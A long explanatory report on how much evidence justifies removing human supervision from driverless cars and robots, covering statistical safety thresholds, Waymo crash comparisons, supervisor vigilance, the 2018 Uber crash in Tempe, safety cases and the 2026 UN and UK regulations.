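Suppose the safety limit is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the goal is a rate a hundred times lower, and the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, which is odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, she needs evidence that multiplies her odds by about 2.1. A record of 69 million miles without a death is enough, because a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of producing it, a car at the safety limit has a 47% chance, and 99 divided by 47 is about 2.1.

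This is a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock required. But with only 10% prior confidence, the car would need to drive 476 million miles, considerably more than their method requires.

The same calculation can justify LEA-1's 400-hour threshold. Suppose the hospital is 90% confident before the trial that its robot needs a tenth as many interventions as the limit allows. About 330 hours without an intervention would then make the hospital 95% confident that the robot is within the limit. If the hospital started out only 50% confident, it would need about 1,300 such hours. A 400-hour threshold is therefore reasonable only if the hospital already has strong evidence that the robot rarely needs intervention, and the robot then needs none during the trial.

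The conclusion depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini offer a way to check such figures. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90%, a manufacturer would need eight comparable robots, all proven to meet the goal, and few could produce that evidence.

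After a death, conservative inference also requires far more driving than the classical calculation. Zhao and colleagues calculate that supporting a claim of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death takes 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, compared with 243 million under the classical calculation. A clean record also can't establish that a car is better than its engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal except the floor.

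Crude failure records can also make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car should brake. The software can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should, and a log that records both as "failure" doesn't distinguish them. They found that even deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. The hospital should therefore record whether its porter intervened because the robot had stopped needlessly or because it was about to hit someone.

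### Starting small

An operator can build confidence in a fleet's safety as it operates, without proving on the first day that it will be safe for its whole life. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can operate before the risk of any mishap exceeds a chosen level. They call this amount the confidence horizon. It grows as the fleet operates without mishaps, so safe operation of a small deployment can help justify a larger one.

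In the main example, the assessor is 92% confident that the vehicles' self-driving system has no dangerous design faults. She accepts a 5% risk of a mishap in future operation, which allows five times as much operation as the vehicles have already completed. For the remaining 8% chance that such a fault exists, the calculation assumes the worst case, a fault rare enough to have probably escaped notice so far but frequent enough to appear later. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without a mishap would justify the other ten months of a one-year pilot.

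Adding vehicles shortens the horizon. Bishop and colleagues imagine five vehicles in a restricted environment such as a mine. After two years they have completed 120 vehicle-months, which supports another 600. The five vehicles would take ten years to complete those. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon shrinks to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. How fast to grow a fleet is therefore a safety decision as well as a commercial one, even though every vehicle stays at the same autonomy level.

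Bishop and colleagues think 92% confidence in a fault-free system is plausible for a simple, well-checked safety monitor in a factory or mine, but not for a car in city traffic. For the first months of a car trial, they start from a weaker assumption, 80% confidence that the accident rate is below one per 100 million kilometres, and accept a 10% risk of an accident. This justifies three times as much further operation as the fleet has already completed without an accident. One car that drives for a month without an accident justifies three cars in the second month, and if those also have no accidents, they justify nine in the third. After that third month, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, enough to keep nine cars on the road for another 4.3 months if there has still been no accident.

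The method assumes that neither the vehicles nor their conditions change, so a summer trial does not support a winter deployment. It also cannot continue after a serious accident, because one so early would destroy the belief on which the calculation rests. Bishop and colleagues consider that a reasonable response to an early accident, but they accept that the method stops being useful once a fleet is so large that even an acceptably safe design will have occasional accidents.

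### Near misses and minor crashes

Since deaths are too rare to count, a developer can count more frequent events, such as near misses, sudden braking, minor crashes and disengagements (when a safety driver takes over). Safety engineers call these *leading indicators*, and call accidents themselves *lagging indicators*. If near misses are a thousand times as common as injuries, a trial can measure the near-miss rate a thousand times sooner.

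The method assumes that crash and death rates rise and fall together. By the RAND figures, human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Dividing a driverless car's crash rate by 174 would give a reliable estimate of its death rate only if the same ratio held for driverless cars.

A ratio taken from human drivers cannot be assumed to hold for driverless cars, because the two have different kinds of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared them using US federal data. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes were also much rarer. In rear-end crashes serious enough to cause an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, the driverless car was usually the one in front. Jang used a language model to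 classify the crashes, and it assigned the right type only about 74% of the time. Checks suggest that these errors do not explain the shortage of single-vehicle crashes, but the finding about turning crashes is less certain.

Disengagements are even weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues find the trend in disengagements useful for planning a test programme but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. The rate can fall because safety drivers have become less attentive, or because engineers have fixed many frequent, harmless faults but not the rare, dangerous ones.

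If the porter stops the robot and nobody is hurt, the log also does not show whether the intervention was needed. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers simulate the moments after an intervention to estimate what would have happened without it. The result depends on the simulation, including how it represents other people's reactions, but it lets a developer separate necessary interventions from needless ones.

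Leading indicators work best within one kind of situation. A developer could count near misses with pedestrians at crossings separately from scrapes in car parks, then compare each count with injuries as the fleet grows. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for assessing machine-learning components, similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Until someone has compared near misses with injuries, a rising count of near misses is a much stronger reason to stop a trial than a falling count is to continue it.

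### After a software update

All these calculations assume that the robot stays the same, and an update breaks that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. On some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix was as likely to reduce the software's reliability as to improve it.

Discarding the old record after every update would waste useful evidence, and keeping all of it would be reckless. Zhao and colleagues make the decision depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Their example continues from the car that had driven 69 million miles without a death:

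| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure, 170 million miles, is oddly more than the old version originally needed. The assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met a very strict goal, but she is only 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of her belief is that the new version just misses the safety limit.

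By the same reasoning, the hospital can keep most of its robot's earlier record after the update that lowers its speed at blind corners, because that change is easy to inspect and unlikely to make the robot more dangerous. If the manufacturer had retrained the system that detects people, nobody could inspect the change in the same way, and the robot might miss people it used to detect. The hospital would have good reason to ask for the full 400 hours again.

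Salako and Muhammad review more recent work that combines the older version's record with prior confidence that the system has no faults. This helps most when the new version has little operating history. Every method still requires an argument that the update did not make the system less safe. For a developer who releases updates every few weeks, that argument may matter more than the total mileage.

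### The crash record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has enough miles to test some of these limits. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by company researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

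Waymo has since extended its figures to more than 220 million miles, through March 2026. EVwire reports the number of crashes avoided and the percentage reductions, which together give approximate crash counts. The ranges below account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
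|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 48 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 67 | 373 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | 155 | 862 | 82% | 79–85% |

A company has an interest in such results, so independent work matters. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts that at 68% below the human rate. Chance variation in a count of 64 gives a range of roughly 59% to 75% for this reduction.

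The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. The rate in Austin was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Because of this variation, an average over the four cities is weak evidence about the rate in another city.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles and reports reductions of 88% in property-damage claims and 92% in bodily-injury claims. Against newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance systems, which are a fairer comparison than the average car on the road, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

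One weakness of the crash comparisons is that researchers have to judge which driverless crashes a person would have reported. Driverless companies must report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, whereas human drivers often report nothing. Under Jang's criteria, 26.8% of crashes were reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's driverless crashes, the 68% reduction would fall to about 60%, which is still large.

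About half of driverless crashes involve a car with no passengers, which makes injuries less likely. Jang found at least one injury in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes and 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Among driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Occupied and empty trips may take place on different routes and at different times, so this correction is approximate too.

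The companies also write the crash descriptions. Waymo is the only one whose mileage IIHS could obtain, so the comparison doesn't show how safe any other company's cars are. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's vehicles drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that crash counts leave out other dangers, such as blocking an emergency vehicle or passing a school bus.

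None of these objections is large enough to overturn the findings for ordinary crashes. The results from Waymo's researchers, IIHS and the insurance data are consistent, and it is reasonable to treat the question as settled for reportable crashes and injury crashes in the main cities where Waymo has operated. There is also a clear improvement for serious injuries, but its size is uncertain because the total is only about three crashes.

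The record does not establish whether the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national human rate, 220 million miles would produce about 2.4 deaths, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 9% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so one company can now drive the 275 million miles that seemed impossible in 2016. But that figure holds only if nobody dies and the cars never change, and developers update their software as the miles accumulate.

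Waymo collected this evidence after it had removed the driver. The evidence can support a decision to keep the cars driverless or to expand the fleet, but a company seeking its first driverless permit has no such record. Most of that company's miles come from cars with a safety driver, who may have prevented the crashes it needs to count.

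## Does a human supervisor keep the early stages safe?

A safety driver can prevent a crash only if she notices the car's mistake in time. A car that makes mistakes every day gives her plenty of practice and good reason to watch. As the car improves, she has less of both, so her supervision tends to weaken just as the car's record starts to look good enough for promotion.

### Why supervisors get worse

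Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because a computer does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer and take over when it fails. Taking over requires control skills, which fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act within seconds can't do that.

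Some of the loss in driving performance is immediate. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an obstacle-avoidance experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering veered further sideways, and had less time to spare before a collision, than people who had been driving manually.

Watching for rare events is difficult in itself. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. When he had people watch a simulated radar display for infrequent signals, their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes. According to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*, this decline remains one of the most robust findings in research on attention.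 Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for rare faults for only about half an hour.

### Recent experiments

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested what happens as drivers get used to supervising a car. In a simulator, 45 people drove the same 25-minute city commute five times over about two weeks, using a level 2 system. For 22 people, the system worked flawlessly. For the other 23, it reached a limit five times per drive and gave a four-second warning each time.

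Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed silently in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed sign and headed for a construction barrier 50 metres further on. At 30 km/h, a driver passing the sign had 5.8 seconds before a collision.

| Outcome | Flawless system (22 drivers) | Announced limits (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
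| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the system's announced limits also reacted faster. This suggests that people supervise a flawless system less well, but Nkusi and colleagues recruited the groups separately, months apart. The second group trusted the system less even before its first drive, so experiencing the limits cannot explain the whole difference. The collisions are harder to dismiss, because three of the 45 drivers hit an obvious barrier after about two hours of use, even though a camera system warned them whenever they looked away for more than five seconds.

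Drivers seem to become less attentive the longer they use partial automation. Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on limited-access roads in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted or to take their hands off the wheel. Distraction matters most when the system fails without warning. In an experiment by Louw and colleagues, reported in *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), distracted drivers responded more slowly to silent lane-keeping failures and left their lane more often.

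A remote supervisor watches a screen instead of a road and may wait days for a failure. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had twelve people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judge whether each of its changes followed a rule. Changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer waits. The experiment was too small to show how much slower a remote supervisor would be after waiting days.

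Giving the supervisor more robots to watch would shorten the waits, but it could also overload her. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes two experiments in which people tracked a target in a driving task while watching for signals. The results, from sessions of about 12 minutes, support the idea that overload, as well as underload, can cause vigilance to decline.

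### A machine 100 times better, with half the harm

A less attentive supervisor can offset much of the benefit of a more reliable car. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car at first fails every 100 miles and its supervisor misses 0.1% of the failures. Later it fails only every 10,000 miles, but she misses 5%. If every missed failure does the same harm, the harm per mile only halves, even though the car fails 100 times less often.

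| Stage | Car fails every | Supervisor misses | Harm occurs every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, supervised | 100 miles | 0.1% | 100,000 miles |
| Later, supervised | 10,000 miles | 5% | 200,000 miles |
| Later, unsupervised | 10,000 miles | No supervisor | 10,000 miles |

The car has become 100 times better, but harm has only halved. If the company now removes the supervisor, harm increases 20-fold.

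A supervisor who covers 100 miles per shift would at first correct one failure per shift, and later one every hundred shifts. If that lack of practice made her miss 10% of failures instead of 5%, the car's improvement would not have reduced harm. A 5% miss rate is plausible, since three of the 45 drivers in the simulator collided, or about 7%. With so few drivers, though, the true rate for that test could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%.

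To match its supervised safety record without a supervisor, the car would have to fail only once in 200,000 miles. By the 3/n formula, showing this would take 600,000 miles with no failures, not even ones the supervisor corrected.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

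| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
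| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time its software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. The delay also gave the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

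The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm had sounded because the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to an alarm, but the one before the crash came too late to help. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

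Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

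The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Its occasional checks had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's drug-impaired crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It recommended that:

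- the federal road safety agency require safety reports from companies that test such cars, and check that they monitor their operators adequately
- Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a test permit
- the association of state vehicle authorities encourage other states to do the same
- Uber finish introducing a formal safety management system

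### What an intervention count leaves out

In the illustrative calculation, the supervisor intervenes 999 times per 100,000 miles at first and 9.5 times later. If she missed half of the later failures instead of 5%, she would intervene only five times. Judged by its intervention rate, the car would look almost twice as good, but it would do ten times as much harm.

The count also depends on when supervisors step in. If they act early, they never find out whether the car would have handled the situation, and if they act too late, the record may show a crash instead of an intervention. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), users of Tesla's FSD driver-assistance system described abrupt interventions and mismatches between their timing and the car's. Intervening can also cause a crash, as when an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and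 hit a parked car.

Company policy can change the number of interventions even if the car stays the same. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. If the software mistook a pedestrian for a bicycle but she crossed safely, the operator had no reason to intervene. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt could report far more interventions with an identical car.

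A large total doesn't solve these problems. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California's test programme. Boggs and colleagues stressed the difference between disengagements that the car starts and those that the human starts. This difference is crucial for a promotion to conditional autonomy because a car that hands over control has at least detected a problem, but if a human steps in before any warning, the car may have missed something that nobody will be watching for after the promotion.

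### Getting better evidence from a supervised trial

Engineers simulate what would have happened without an intervention by replaying the recorded sensor data up to the moment the human intervened, then letting the software continue in a virtual copy of the scene. If the simulated car hits someone, the developer should count the event as a serious failure even though nobody was hurt.

After the Tempe crash, engineers simulated whether other safeguards would have saved Herzberg. Volvo tested 20 variations of her movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber found that its software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had a stake in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing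 organisation, provided a useful check by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

The assumption about sensors matters because the Tempe failure began with a classification error. A simulation that supplied the software with a correctly labelled pedestrian would have hidden the fault. Replaying raw sensor data avoids this problem until the simulated car leaves the real car's path, after which the simulation has to generate the sensor data.

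*Shadow mode* tests the software without giving it control. A human drives while the software receives sensor data and calculates what it would do, and engineers examine the cases where the two disagree. The driver keeps her skills and has a strong reason to watch the road. In Tempe, where operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, shadow mode could have exposed the software's unstable classifications without letting it put anyone at risk.

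However, shadow mode never shows the results of the software's own decisions. If the software would have changed lanes and the human did not, nobody learns what would have happened. A careful human driver may also keep the car out of situations that the software would have created. Shadow mode is therefore better for testing whether a car recognises people and predicts their movements than for testing whether it can complete a journey.

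Once the software has control, the developer also needs to monitor the supervisor. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds and reports that person to a manager. The monitoring system in Nkusi and colleagues' simulator allowed five seconds for a single glance and ten seconds in total within any 30. The Tempe operator's last look down lasted about five seconds, so it might not have triggered a warning under the first limit. But earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, which would have triggered one under either limit.

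Cameras can show where a supervisor is looking, but not whether she has understood what she sees. Bainbridge similarly pointed out that operators required to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Planted test events, such as sending the hospital robot towards the wrong room, can also measure how often a supervisor misses a failure, but this takes many tests. By the 3/n formula, she would have to catch about 60 in a row to show that she misses fewer than 5%, and about 3,000 to show that she misses fewer than 0.1%. The developer can pool results from several supervisors, though the average may look good even if one of them rarely watches. The tests also have to be unpredictable, because people watch more closely when they expect one.

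Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work. Some distrust helps a supervisor catch failures, as the drivers who encountered announced limits suggest, but constant fake failures would teach the supervisor little about real ones. A developer could run most tests in a simulator or on a closed course and stage only a few on the road, with an independent brake ready to stop the car if the supervisor misses a failure.

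### The case for supervised stages

An imperfect supervisor is still much better than none. In the illustrative calculation, she prevents 95% of the harm even after her attention declines. In the simulator, 42 of the 45 drivers avoided a barrier that the system ignored. Some people stay wary of a system that works well. One FSD user with experience of monitoring aircraft systems described "always looking for it to make a mistake".

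Supervised driving also exposes a car to situations that its engineers did not plan for. Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and the operators regularly met them during supervised trials, but the company still did not design its software to account for them.

The Tempe crash is strong evidence against relying on one unmonitored person, but much weaker evidence against supervision in general. An attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and the Volvo's own automatic braking might have too. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. By the same reasoning, a company should strengthen supervision as its cars improve. Before it removes a second operator, it should measure how many failures one operator misses when working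 alone.

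## Who signs for a promotion, and on what grounds?

A company that wants to remove its safety drivers cannot rely on any one kind of evidence. Supervised miles include the drivers' corrections, simulations rest on assumptions about how other people behave, and track tests cover only the situations an engineer thought of. A *safety case* combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and someone then has to judge that argument and sign.

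### How a safety case works

A safety case contains claims, evidence, arguments and assumptions. A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. The evidence consists of test results, operating records and analyses, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence supports the claim. The assumptions are conditions that the argument depends on but does not prove.

Suppose a company runs taxis with safety drivers in one district of a city and wants to take the drivers out. Its main claim is that software version 8.2 is at least as safe as a careful human driver on the district's mapped streets, in daylight, without snow, at up to 30 mph. The company supports this with smaller claims, including these three:

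| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects people in time to stop | Track tests with dummies, and replays of every intervention near a pedestrian | The tests include every way of crossing the street that the cars have recorded | People will go on crossing in those ways |
| The car detects its own sensor faults | It detected all 600 faults that engineers introduced | By the 3/n formula, it misses at most 0.5% of such faults | Real faults resemble the introduced ones |
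| A stopped car is not a danger for long | In 50 drills, staff reached the car within 15 minutes | Traffic can pass a stopped car for that long | No more than three cars stop at once |

The second claim matters most for this promotion, because the safety driver used to catch faults that the car missed. If the engineers produced every fault by unplugging a sensor, six hundred successes are weak evidence that the car will notice dirt building up slowly on a lens. The third claim fails if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every car in the district stops. A good reviewer therefore spends more time on the assumptions than on the number of tests.

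A threshold such as LEA-1's 400 hours determines whether a system qualifies for promotion but doesn't explain why meeting it is sufficient. A safety case includes reasons that can be challenged, but it needs a reviewer skilled enough to challenge them.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of machines that work without human supervision. It lists topics that a safety case must cover, such as sensor faults, maintenance, misuse and the behaviour of other road users, along with common mistakes in arguing about them. It also requires an assessment by someone independent of the developers. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance, so two companies can both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

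ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, focuses more on how engineers produce the evidence. It covers road vehicles at J3016 levels 3 and 4, from the first safety goals through design and testing to monitoring in use. It builds on one older standard for hazards caused by faulty electronics and another for hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as when a working camera fails to distinguish a pale lorry from the sky.

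### How a company finds out that an assumption was wrong

A company writes its safety case before it removes the human driver, and some of its assumptions will probably turn out to be false. UL 4600 therefore calls for *safety performance indicators*. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the company can no longer rely on that claim, even if nobody has been hurt.

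For example, the taxi company might assume that a car loses track of a nearby pedestrian for more than half a second at most once per 10,000 miles. It should then see no more than about five such lapses over the next 50,000 miles. A fleet that met the assumption would have only about a 0.5% chance of recording 12 or more, so if the logs contain 12, the company should put the drivers back, or keep the cars off the streets where the lapses happen, until it finds the cause.

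Like the hospital robot, a car cannot log a lapse involving a pedestrian it never detected, so people also have to check a random sample of the raw recordings.

Indicators also vary in how well they distinguish danger from ordinary driving. The European Commission tested two on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, reports a score of 0.883 for the distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for the time to a collision. The first score means that the indicator would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Crashes are so rare that an indicator with that accuracy would still produce far more false alarms than correct ones, which makes it better suited to tracking a whole fleet than to judging a single event.

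### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards, known as WP.29, voted for the first global rules on automated driving. It adopted two instruments because countries regulate car safety in two ways. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone sells it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

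| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it | Serves as a template for national rules |
| Who assesses the safety case | A type approval authority or its technical service | Whoever national law designates |
| Effect abroad | Other countries that apply it recognise the approval | None until a country acts |

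In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the framework to enter into force in about a month. No. 185 is on a much slower timetable and was still a draft on 30 July, according to a formal notice (United Nations, 2026). It counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, by late January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation already exists. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it and three abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

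The technical requirements are largely the same. Both instruments apply from J3016 level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the drafts. They require a manufacturer to:

- run a *safety management system*, the procedures by which it controls risk from development to the end of service, and submit it to audits
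- write a safety case for the automated driving system
- test the system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads
- monitor the vehicles in use and report safety problems
- fit a recorder that stores data about the automated driving

These requirements carry more weight than tests with fixed pass marks, Japan's representative explained, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Authorities may still ask for demonstrations or more tests. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a late amendment to the Global Technical Regulation that requires manufacturers to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools. Whoever signs for a promotion needs that information, because a simulation that assumes perfect sensors cannot support a claim about faulty ones.

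The system has to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define this driver or explain how to demonstrate equivalence. A car needs about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that it matches the average driver's rate of reported crashes. If a careful driver crashes half as often, the car needs twice as many miles to show that it matches that driver. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison, but does not treat any one method as better. Whoever signs the approval therefore has to judge the choice of driver for the comparison as well as the car's results.

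The alliance also objected to the draft's statement that the system's driving "shall not cause" collisions. No signatory could honestly promise that about any car. The alliance would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk, which is also in the draft and which a safety case can argue for.

### Who approves, and what follows a serious failure

Under Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer applies to the authority of one country, and other countries that apply the Regulation recognise the result. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to the countries that receive an approval, and the United Kingdom replied that it applied only to the authority granting it. Many countries may therefore rely on the competence of one authority.

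The Global Technical Regulation leaves the choice of assessor to each country. China published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. The United States has no equivalent, and American manufacturers still certify their own vehicles. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, the United States is expected under the 1998 agreement to consider putting the global regulation into national law, or to notify WP.29 if it can't. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

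Neither instrument automatically allows driverless cars onto public roads. According to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), countries must issue their own approvals based on the framework. A regulator may also add permissions for a particular service, such as California's permits for driverless cars or the certificates that ships carry.

After a serious failure, a manufacturer first has to report it. The draft Global Technical Regulation would require prompt notice of critical events, a short-term report on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends, according to Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation. The thresholds for reporting include medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that these could cover a case where someone gets a bandage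 from a pharmacy. Reports like that would waste some of a regulator's time, but a missed warning could do much more harm. Consumer Reports wants each report to state whether the car had left its ODD and whether it had asked for help. It also wants companies to disclose their mileage, without which crash counts mean little.

Reporting a failure does not by itself demote the system. Under the 1958 agreement, the authority that granted an approval can withdraw it if vehicles no longer match the approved type. In the United States, NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall. A false assumption in the safety case is harder to deal with, because every car may still match the approved type. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. A British paper for the same working group lists unanswered questions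 about what a system must do after an emergency stop, including when it must deactivate a feature. The rules still need a clear equivalent of LEA-1's automatic suspension.

### Responsibility under the UK Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows how a law can attach duties to a promotion before anything goes wrong. The government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and may authorise it with conditions. The Act then divides responsibility among three roles:

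| Role | Who fills it | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives itself |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who may have to take over | Driving after a valid request to take over, and matters such as insurance |
| Licensed operator | A company that runs journeys without a user-in-charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as breakdowns |

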